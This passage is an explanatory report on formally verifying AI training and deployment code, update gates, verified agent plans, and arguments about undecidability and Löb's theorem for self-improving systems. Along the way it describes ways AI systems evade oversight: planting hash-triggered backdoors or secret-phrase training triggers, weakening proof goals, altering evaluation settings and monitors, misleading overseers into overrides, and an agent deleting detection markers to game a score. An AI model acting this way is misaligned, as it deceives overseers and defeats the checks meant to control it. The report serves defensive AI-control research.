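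Proving such properties should be practical for a short routine that compares an answer with a known solution. Many rewards instead come from another AI model that scores the answer. A proof could then show that the code passes the answer to the right model and records the score correctly, but not that the score itself is sound.

### Correct training and the trained model

Suppose a company proved every layer of its training code correct, including limits on rounding errors. It would know that each training step computes

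new weights = *U*(old weights, examples, rewards)

to within a stated error, where *U* is the update that people specified. But this tells the company nothing about how a model with the final weights will behave, or whether anyone chose the examples and rewards well.

For example, suppose the reward is the rating that users give each answer, and users tend to prefer answers that flatter them. Correct code will then train the model to flatter people, and may do so more effectively than code with bugs. Similarly, an AI system that chooses the training data can include examples that teach its successor to behave differently when the input contains a secret phrase. Correct code will train the successor on those examples along with the rest.

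Nobody knows how to close this gap by proving more about *U*. Training applies *U* a very large number of times to an enormous amount of text, and no known method can derive from the formula what the resulting model will do when someone asks it for help with a crime. People have to test and study the trained model itself. Verified training code makes that easier because, if the model behaves badly, developers can look for the cause in the data, the rewards and the model's design without wondering whether the software trained it as they specified.

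## Verifying deployment code and updates to it

A proof about training code doesn't show how the trained model will behave, so people also need deployment code that limits what the model can do, whatever it has learned. The table lists the parts of that code whose requirements are easiest to state.

| Part | Possible requirement | Verified so far |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | An action goes ahead only if the company's policy allows it | A model of Amazon's Cedar language, which tests compare with the running code |
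| Isolation | A program can reach only its own memory, files and network addresses | Small operating-system kernels such as seL4 and xv6 |
| Cryptography | The code computes the function that the published standard defines | Parts of Microsoft's SymCrypt library, and Signal's core protections |
| Logging | Every action appears in the log before it takes effect, and nobody can remove an entry | No complete logging system among the projects described here |
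| Update installation | The installer accepts only approved versions | Some of the hash and signature algorithms that an installer needs |

### Cedar, a language for permissions

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules about who may do what. A company that runs an AI agent might have three policies:

- Permit the agent to read files in the project folder.
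- Permit engineers to change evaluation settings.
- Forbid changes to evaluation settings while a run is in progress.

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. The agent can therefore never change evaluation settings, and engineers can change them only between runs. Cedar has no loops, so every decision finishes, and an SMT solver can check properties of the policies across all possible requests.

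Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean to serve as its specification (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). They proved seven properties of the model, including that a matching "forbid" policy always blocks a request and that the order of the policies never affects the decision.

The hardest proof concerned Cedar's validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them. If a policy causes an error during a decision, Cedar ignores that policy, so a misspelled name in a "forbid" policy could stop it from ever forbidding anything. The developers proved that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error, as long as requests have the expected form. This proof took 18 person-days, according to de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026).

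The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714. But customers run a separate program, which has 15,693 lines of Rust. The developers test this program against the model. Every day, a fuzzing tool generates millions of policies and requests, runs them through both and reports any disagreement.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. Random testing exposed 21 more:

- Ten were disagreements between the Rust code and the model. For example, the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal (base-8) numbers, and the model did not.
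- Eight were in the code that reads and formats policies, which has no Lean model.
- Three were validator faults that the developers found before they had finished the proof.

The tests also missed at least nine bugs. One made the validator run forever on certain rare inputs, and the developers found it only because Lean required a proof that the validator always stops. Another was a mistake in how the Rust code checked group membership.

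Random testing is good at finding honest mistakes but weak against a hostile author. Suppose an AI system changed the Rust code to allow every request from a user whose name has a particular cryptographic hash. The fuzzer would almost certainly never generate such a name. One defence is to run both the Rust and Lean versions and allow a request only if they agree. The Lean version is fast enough for this, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision in the developers' tests, compared with 10 for the Rust version. But the two would still share the Rust code that reads the policies.

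A proof that the Rust code matches the model would be stronger. In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues decided against attempting one because tools for verifying Rust supported too little of the language and sometimes handled large programs poorly. Those tools have since improved a lot.

### Cryptographic code in Rust

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust, slightly more than Cedar's production code. Some of it belongs to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, and the rest is experimental. Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents then prove that the translation computes what the standard requires and never crashes.

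The formal specifications total 2,827 lines, while the agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proofs. The researchers estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. Early in the project, they needed about six months to verify one component. An agent now takes about a week to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm, and people then review it for a few days.

One of the bugs they found was in code for FrodoKEM, the key-exchange method that Philipp's agents also implemented. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines the differences into one number *d*, which is 0 only if the lists match. It then subtracts 1 from *d*, shifts the bits right and keeps the last eight.

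- If *d* is 0, subtracting 1 wraps round to a number whose bits are all 1, and the result is 255.
- If *d* is 768, subtracting 1 gives 767. The code moved the bits 8 places, which gives 2. Moving them 16 places gives 0, the correct result.

Because of this mistake, the program could return a value that depended on secret data even after a security check failed. The theorem covers every pair of lists, so no one could prove it until the code was corrected.

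These proofs still rely on the Rust compiler, the translation into Lean and the hardware. They don't cover leaks through timing, and Aeneas doesn't support concurrent code.

### A gate for updates

An *update gate* decides whether to install a change to deployment code. It could work as follows when the author is an AI system.

1. People approve a specification and store it, together with the checker, where the AI system cannot change either.
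2. The AI system submits a complete new version, including its configuration files, and a proof that this version meets the specification.
3. The gate calculates a cryptographic hash of the submitted files, so that nobody can swap them later.
4. The gate builds the theorem from the submitted files and its own copy of the specification.
5. The checker tests whether the proof establishes that theorem, using only permitted axioms and within a time limit.
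6. If the check fails or runs out of time, the gate rejects the change and the old version keeps running. The AI system can try again.
7. If the check succeeds, the gate signs the hash and logs its decision. The installer accepts only files with a signed hash and a higher version number than the current one.

Step 4 is essential for the same reason that a receiver of proof-carrying code must regenerate the verification condition. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions or weakened goals. For example, a model could restrict the goal "the agent never writes to the log" to a date that doesn't exist, so that any program would satisfy it.

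Configuration and specifications need the same protection as code. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had altered evaluation settings and weakened safety monitoring. A proof that a monitor works correctly gives little assurance if a change to a settings file can switch the monitor off. The theorem should therefore cover every setting the AI system can change, and the gate should block changes to all others.

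When an update only tidies or speeds up the code, the old version can again serve as the specification. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that automatically writes the equivalence theorem for each reorganised function. In its published examples, the proof only expands both definitions and confirms that they are identical. An update that introduced a new algorithm would need a longer proof.

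### A working gate for permission policies

AutoCedar, a system for writing Cedar policies, comes close to such a gate. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, divide its target into floors and ceilings. A *floor* is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a *ceiling* is a set that the policy must stay within. Let *P* be the set of requests that the policy allows, *L* everything in the floors and *U* everything that the ceilings leave open. The requirement is

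*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*.

Suppose a floor requires auditors to have access to all logs, and a ceiling bars agents from changing the logs. A policy that denies all access would satisfy the ceiling but not the floor.

AutoCedar sets the target before a language model writes the policy. If a check fails, AutoCedar indicates whether the policy should be tighter or looser and usually gives an example of a request that the policy handles wrongly. The model cannot change the target and must send any suspected mistake in it back for review. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

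AutoCedar met the given target in all 221 benchmark tasks with either of two models, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. In a separate test, it had to work out the target from ordinary language. Its policy matched an independently written one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed every check but differed from the correct one. The targets in those cases must have been wrong or too loose.

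### Changing the specification

Some updates need a new specification, for example because a company wants to give an agent a new tool or reviewers have found a mistake in the old rules. The AI system can propose the change, but people should approve it, and anyone whose update the gate has just blocked should not be one of the approvers. These approvers should also have to approve changes to the gate itself.

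Adding a condition to a policy can make it look stricter while allowing more. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that can apply bulk discounts to orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one did not. Cedar's analysis tool labels the change "more permissive".

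*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes verified models of such tools. The models translate a question about two policies into a formula and use an SMT solver to look for a request that one policy allows and the other doesn't. Torlak proved in Lean that five of these analyses are sound and complete if the solver is correct. The basic framework took 158 hours to write and 505 to prove, but adding the five analyses took one working day. As with Cedar itself, the production service runs a separate Rust version, and AWS tests it against the Lean version every day.

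An update gate could use the same comparison to decide how much review a new specification needs. If

*L*ₒₗ𝒹 ⊆ *L*ₙₑ𝓌 and *U*ₙₑ𝓌 ⊆ *U*ₒₗ𝒹,

then every policy that meets the new specification also meets the old one. People have already judged all such policies acceptable, so they only need to check that the new rules don't block useful work. Any other change could let in something new and needs a full review.

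AutoCedar makes these reviews smaller by recording which sentence of the requirements led to each part of the target. When a reviewer corrects one part, the other parts keep their approval, but AutoCedar checks the new policy against the whole revised target. It also allows a language model to act as the reviewer, which is risky for a gate meant to restrain AI systems.

Changing the specification language itself takes longer. When Cedar's developers added dates and times, they spent 26 person-days clarifying the proposal and updating the Lean model and its proofs, and another eight on the analysis tools.

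Companies also need a way to respond when they must address a serious flaw before a proof can be completed. They could prepare a restricted mode in advance that denies almost every request. This mode stays within every ceiling, so it is safe to switch on quickly, although it interrupts useful work.

### Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

Software companies already have ways to track where a program came from, but these don't show what the program does.

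| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key approved these exact bytes | Whether the key's owner was honest, careful and still in control of the key |
| Provenance record | A build system states which source code and tools it used | Whether the build system was honest, and what the source does |
| Reproducible build | Independent builders get the same bytes from the same source | What the source does, and whether all the builders used the same corrupted compiler |
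| Proof about the source | The source meets its specification | Whether the program that runs matches the source |
| Proof about the binary | These exact bytes meet their specification | Whether the machine runs these bytes, and everything outside the specification |

To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove anything that varies from one build to the next, such as the date. Several people can then compile the source on separate machines and compare hashes. If one machine adds hidden code, its hash will differ. The kind of change Thompson described would go unnoticed if every builder used the same altered compiler.

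A reproducible build and a verified compiler together extend a proof about source code to the binary. The proved property then holds wherever the binary came from. Provenance is still useful because it helps people find out who introduced a fault that the specification did not cover.

### Checking what an agent plans to do

Deployment code often lets an agent choose its own actions, and people can require evidence for each action as well as for the code. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposes that an agent write out its whole plan in a restricted language before using any tools. A verifier then checks the plan against formal rules, and the plan runs only if it passes.

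Suppose a user asks for a summary of their emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to send the summary to an outsider. An ordinary agent may obey them. In Meijer's design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any emails, so the instructions can't add a step. If someone tricks the agent into including sending the summary out in the original plan, the verifier can trace the data from the inbox to the outside address and reject the plan.

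Meijer also shows how a rule can be too weak. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires only that these two files no longer exist. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. The remedy is a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to stay the same:

for every file *f* other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, *f* exists afterwards if and only if it existed before.

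In his talk *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer argues that agents should be "guilty until proven safe". Wrongly blocking a plan does little harm, because the agent can quickly write another. He gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. The dealer first has to write formal rules that define which sales are permitted. An SMT solver then looks for a sale that the plan would allow but the rules would not.

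Meijer keeps run-time checks for facts that are unknown until the plan runs. His method limits how far an agent can adapt partway through a task, and he notes that nobody has formally measured how planning ahead affects the quality of the agent's work.

### Certificates for actions and outputs

An agent may also have to convince another organisation, without revealing private data, that an action follows the rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes translating each rule into an expression that equals 0 if the rule holds and is positive otherwise. The condition *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication.

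For example, suppose an agent may pay only supplier 4 or supplier 7, and the total must equal price times quantity. With supplier *s*, price *p*, quantity *q* and total *t*, the rule becomes

(*s* − 4)² × (*s* − 7)² + (*t* − *p* × *q*)² = 0.

If *s* = 7, *p* = 3, *q* = 5 and *t* = 15, the expression is 0. If the agent tries to pay 16, the expression is 1.

The agent then supplies a short cryptographic proof that values satisfying the equation exist. The receiver can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing the price. But the agent could invent a price that fits the total, unless something ties *p* to the real invoice.

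*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output*, which extends proof-carrying code from programs to the answers of AI systems. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a program can check. The AI system takes signed inputs *x* and produces an output *y* and a proof that φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. In one of the paper's three case studies, the rule concerns a tax calculation.

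Before acting on the output, the user records a *commitment* to the inputs, output, rule and proof in a ledger that only allows additions. The commitment keeps these secret until the user reveals them, and the user can't change them after recording it. An auditor can later establish what the user relied on and when.

| Method | What it proves | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified plans | Every run of the plan follows the formal rules | Writing the rules, and one check per plan | The rules are right, and the tools do what their specifications promise |
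| Certificates of validity | Some values exist for which the action follows the rule | A cryptographic proof per action; Gabbay leaves measuring its cost to future work | The cryptography and the translation into equations are sound, and the public data are correct |
| Proof-carrying output | The output follows from the signed inputs under the published rule | A proof and a ledger entry per decision | The inputs are true, the rule is right and the timestamp is reliable |

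Verified plans seem the most practical option for most agents within one company, because the company already controls the tools and can see the data. Cryptographic certificates are more useful when the two sides don't trust each other or can't share information.

### What stays outside the proofs

A proof about deployment code assumes that the hardware works. A fault that changes one bit in memory could turn "deny" into "allow". Error-correcting memory and repeated calculations make this less likely, but no proof about the software can rule it out.

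Concurrency across a data centre is also hard to verify. Cedar's theorems describe the right decision for the data it receives. If a company withdraws an agent's permission but one server still has an old copy of the permissions, Cedar can correctly apply its rules to outdated data. According to de Moura, a tool called Veil has verified 16 protocols for coordinating many machines. But a proof about a protocol covers its design, and the programs that implement it could still contain mistakes.

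People with override rights can bypass the gate, and an AI system could mislead them into doing so. A company can require two people to approve each override and make overrides expire automatically. These measures limit the damage from one person's mistake, but they do not ensure that the decision to override is correct.

The largest gap is in what the model writes and requests within its permissions. In AWS's discount example, the model can't alter the signed token that gives the customer's status, but it does supply the order size. A policy can reject orders outside a permitted range, but it can't check whether the customer asked for 60 items or 600. A verified mail server can ensure that an agent writes only to colleagues, but not that its messages are true.

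## Whether a system can vouch for its successor

An update gate is useful only if someone can prove that new code meets its specification. Some researchers argue that nobody could do this for a very capable AI system, because no algorithm can decide how every program behaves. Gödel's work raises a separate difficulty when an AI system approves its own successor by reasoning about what that successor will prove.

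### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make the best-known argument from undecidability in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that returns "true" if running the program *R* on the input *D* would harm people. A control system would block *R* if so and allow it otherwise. They adapt the proof of Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can compute Harm, using a program that harms people only after another program halts.

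Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person, by assuming that it must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. They set formal verification aside because it works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use an ordinary programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They say approximate methods might work, but always with some error.

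Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. They added that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. One of them wrote in the online discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* that the argument from undecidability proves too much, since it implies that nobody can establish anything about any program.

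Even if the assumption about simulation is true, it doesn't support the conclusion. An operating system can run any program a user gives it, and seL4's proofs still establish limits on what those programs can reach. seL4 is also written in C, an ordinary programming language.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. Their control system must be both sound, blocking everything harmful, and complete, allowing everything harmless. A sandbox that blocks some harmless actions doesn't count, though it may protect people perfectly well. Undecidability makes some errors unavoidable, but they can all be refusals of harmless actions.

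In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can still have provable limits. For example, a final test can keep every reward between 0 and 1 even if nobody can predict which reward a complicated routine will return.

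### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check every possible AI system. They propose starting with components that people have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Every system would also have to stop within a limited number of steps. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the software running it can cut off a long answer. An agent that calls the model in a loop needs its own limit.

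Such a system could in principle be tested on every possible input, but a real model has far too many inputs for this, so Melo and colleagues prefer a filter. A judge function examines each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a default that passes. The filtered system satisfies the judge by construction.

The filter works, but only as well as its judge function, and nobody has an adequate formal definition of harmlessness for the judge to use. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee alignment. If the judge examines each output separately, an agent could also do harm through a series of individually acceptable outputs.

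### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) extends the undecidability argument to self-modification, modelled as a rule Φ that turns each program *x* into its successor Φ(*x*). Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some rules Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program *x* whether *x* and Φ(*x*) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe).

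The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same safety status as its successor". This property depends only on a program's behaviour if programs that behave the same way have successors that behave the same way. It is non-trivial if at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and a program that never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify that a safe system will stay safe unless its behaviour has stopped changing, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The undecidability comes from programs not already known to be safe.

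For other rules, the question is undecidable even for safe programs. Suppose a program answers the input 0 with the text of a second program, and the successor runs that second program before answering anything. The successor then answers every input only if the second program halts. But an update gate needs a proof about only the one successor that someone has proposed, not a way to predict the successors of all safe programs. It can reject the proposed successor if no proof arrives.

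A system can also keep changing while preserving a property. If every version of a reward routine ends with the same range test, the rest of the routine can change completely and the rewards will stay in range. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ can avoid the theorem, though doing so reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

The paper also argues that one AI system can't solve the problem by supervising another. A weaker supervisor sees only part of the system's behaviour and can miss a violation, while an equally capable one needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. This reasoning assumes that a weaker supervisor can only test a program on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker instead reads the program's text and a proof that covers every input, so it can be far simpler than the system it checks, and it doesn't have to modify itself.

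Gumbau Mezquita's reply to Melo and colleagues has a similar weakness. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds for finite machines of every size. But people can still prove particular properties for every size, as when they prove a loop correct for any number of repetitions.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

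The problem of self-reference would remain even if every program came with a proof. Let *T* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has proofs a program can check. Let □*A* mean "*T* has a proof of *A*". *T* can express this statement because numbers can encode proofs.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if *T* is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

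If *T* proves □*A* → *A*, then *T* proves *A*.

The formula □*A* → *A* means "if *T* has a proof of *A*, then *A* is true". Anyone who relies on *T* believes this for every *A*, but *T* can prove it only when *T* can also prove *A* itself. This limit is Löb's theorem, which follows from Gödel's in four steps.

1. Suppose *T* proves □*A* → *A*. Let *T*′ be *T* with the added axiom "*A* is false".
2. *T*′ proves that *T* has no proof of *A*, because such a proof would make *A* true.
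3. If *T* has no proof of *A*, adding "*A* is false" can't create a contradiction. *T*′ therefore proves that *T*′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *T*′ must be inconsistent. So *T* together with "*A* is false" leads to a contradiction, which means that *T* proves *A*.

### Tiling agents and the loss of strength

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent with that design can approve a successor with the same design, much as identical tiles can cover a floor.

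Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check every action in advance. It has to use a general argument instead:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
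3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is □*A* → *A*, where *A* says that a particular action is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. So the agent will act on its own proofs but can't approve a successor that would act on the same kind of proof.

A stronger system postpones the problem. Let *T*₀ be *T*, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves safe is safe, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀, where the chain stops. Starting with a system that has this axiom for every *Tₙ* doesn't help much, because its successor must use a particular *Tₙ*. If that is *T*₁₀₀₀, only a thousand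 more generations can follow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described some ways around this but considered them only partial solutions.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) reaches the related conclusion that, under idealised assumptions and for one theoretical type of intelligence, an AI system can't create a more intelligent one "without outside help". The tiling result limits only what an AI system can approve by proof, so a system that doesn't insist on a proof can still build the successor.

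People who verify proof assistants face the same limit. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own 400-line kernel, leaving out the rules for definitions. HOL Light can't prove its full logic consistent, so he used the full logic to prove that a version without infinite sets is consistent, and a version with an extra axiom to prove that the full logic is consistent. This is much like *T*₁ vouching for *T*₀. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and verified an implementation in CakeML.

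Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a form of "if *A* is provable, then *A*" in HOL4. They had to assume that a "large cardinal", an extremely large infinite set, exists. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, the principle covers a certain kind of statement provable in HOL's model of itself. The researchers also extended the principle towards machine self-verification, but this requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

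Agents that estimate probabilities instead of demanding proofs can avoid Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems that describe when such agents have no reason to modify themselves. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it probably chose red the first time, it chooses red again, although always choosing green would earn more. An agent with this weakness would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

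One of the theorems therefore assumes that such problems never arise. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and present their results as preliminary.

### A fixed checker outside the chain

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise if a fixed checker, outside the AI systems, checks every version against a fixed specification. Suppose version 1 writes version 2 and a proof in *T* that version 2 meets the specification. The checker only has to confirm the proof. Version 1 never has to show that everything *T* proves is true, because people made that judgement when they chose *T* and the checker. Their judgement covers version 1,000 as well as version 2, so nothing weakens from one version to the next. Chlipala's argument about self-compiling compilers has the same structure.

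The specification should cover only version 2's own behaviour. It can require that version 2 stays within certain limits and installs new code only through the gate, since neither requirement involves the truth of future proofs. If it also required all of version 2's descendants to act safely, a proof about version 2 would have to show that whatever the checker accepts later is safe, and the obstacle would return.

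A company may eventually want a faster checker. If the new checker uses the same logic, its author can prove that it accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because this proof compares two programs and doesn't have to show that the logic is sound.

Strengthening the logic is harder. Sometimes *T* can prove that new axioms won't introduce a contradiction unless *T* already contains one. This is enough for a specification that a program *never* does something. If the program did do it, the system could disprove the claim from a record of that run, so a consistent system can't prove such a claim when it is false.

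A consistent proof system can still prove a false claim that a program *eventually* does something. If a system *T* is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when the false axiom "*T* is inconsistent" is added. The enlarged system proves that a program searching for a contradiction in *T* will eventually find one, but the search runs forever.

If the new axioms allow a proof that *T* is consistent, *T* can't offer even a conditional assurance that they are harmless. con-leche's consistency proof relies on an assumption of this kind about set theory. People have to decide whether to accept such axioms, and an AI system seeking approval for its successor shouldn't decide for them.

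A system can still change many of its own rules under a fixed checker. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language whose programs can change how the language works. A gate accepts each change only if it comes with a Lean proof that it extends the language without altering existing meanings. For example, the gate accepted a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The gate's own rules can change too, but only through another gate one level up. Lean's kernel checks the proofs and stays outside all these levels.

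### Proofs of benefit and benchmark tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a design for a system that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. While it works, it also looks for a new program and a proof of this statement:

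Switching to the new program now gives higher expected utility than continuing with the current one.

If it finds both, it switches. Continuing would include looking for a still better program, so if the axioms are right, the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile.

The design has remained largely theoretical. Describing a realistic environment in axioms is very hard, and so is proving that one large program will do better in it than another. Because of Gödel's theorem, some changes may be useful but impossible to prove useful. The Löbian obstacle can also arise if a new program's benefit depends on whether the proofs it later acts on are true.

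In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code around it. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code and tests the new version on programming tasks. New agents that can still edit code join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because their descendants may do better.

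After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found better ways to edit files and to compare several attempted solutions.

These are large gains, but they don't guarantee anything about other tasks. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about limited testing implies that, whatever finite set of tasks the researchers use in each round, a sequence of agents could pass all of them and always fail on some other task. The benchmarks also measured ability, not safety. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on.

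Before installing a new version of a system, a company could require a proof that it stays within its limits and use benchmarks to decide whether it is better than the old one. Misleading benchmark results might then lead the company to install a worse version, but that version would still have to stay within the proved limits.

### Proofs from an untrusted superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controlling AI systems much more capable than people. People could check an AI system's proofs whatever its aims, as with proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed hardware that provably follows a specification, and "provable contracts" that use such hardware to enforce formal rules. Melo and colleagues regard undecidability as a further reason to build systems this way, since people can't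 expect to verify an arbitrary system after it is finished.

The proofs that AI systems have since written for xv6 and Signal's library make the proposal much more realistic than it was in 2023. Even a superintelligence can't prove a false statement in a sound logic, but it might exploit a bug in the checker, like those in Lean's kernel.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a symbolic model, not directly to the physical world. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can never help anyone make a dangerous virus, for example, people would need a model of how every possible DNA sequence could affect living things, and biologists have nothing close to one.

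One could prove a narrower theorem, that the machine's software makes only sequences on an approved list. This is practical, but experts would still have to judge which sequences belong on the list. Someone could also replace a chip or alter the chemicals, and the theorem would then no longer describe the real machine.

Proofs about code also leave out what a model has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI tools will extract the algorithms models have learned and rewrite them as ordinary programs, which people could then verify. In 2024, Tegmark and other researchers tried this with small networks trained on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and recovered correct Python programs for 32 of them. Nobody knows whether skills such as giving medical advice can be reduced to a program that people could specify and verify. If a company extracted such a program but kept running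 the original model, it would also need a proof that the two produce the same outputs.
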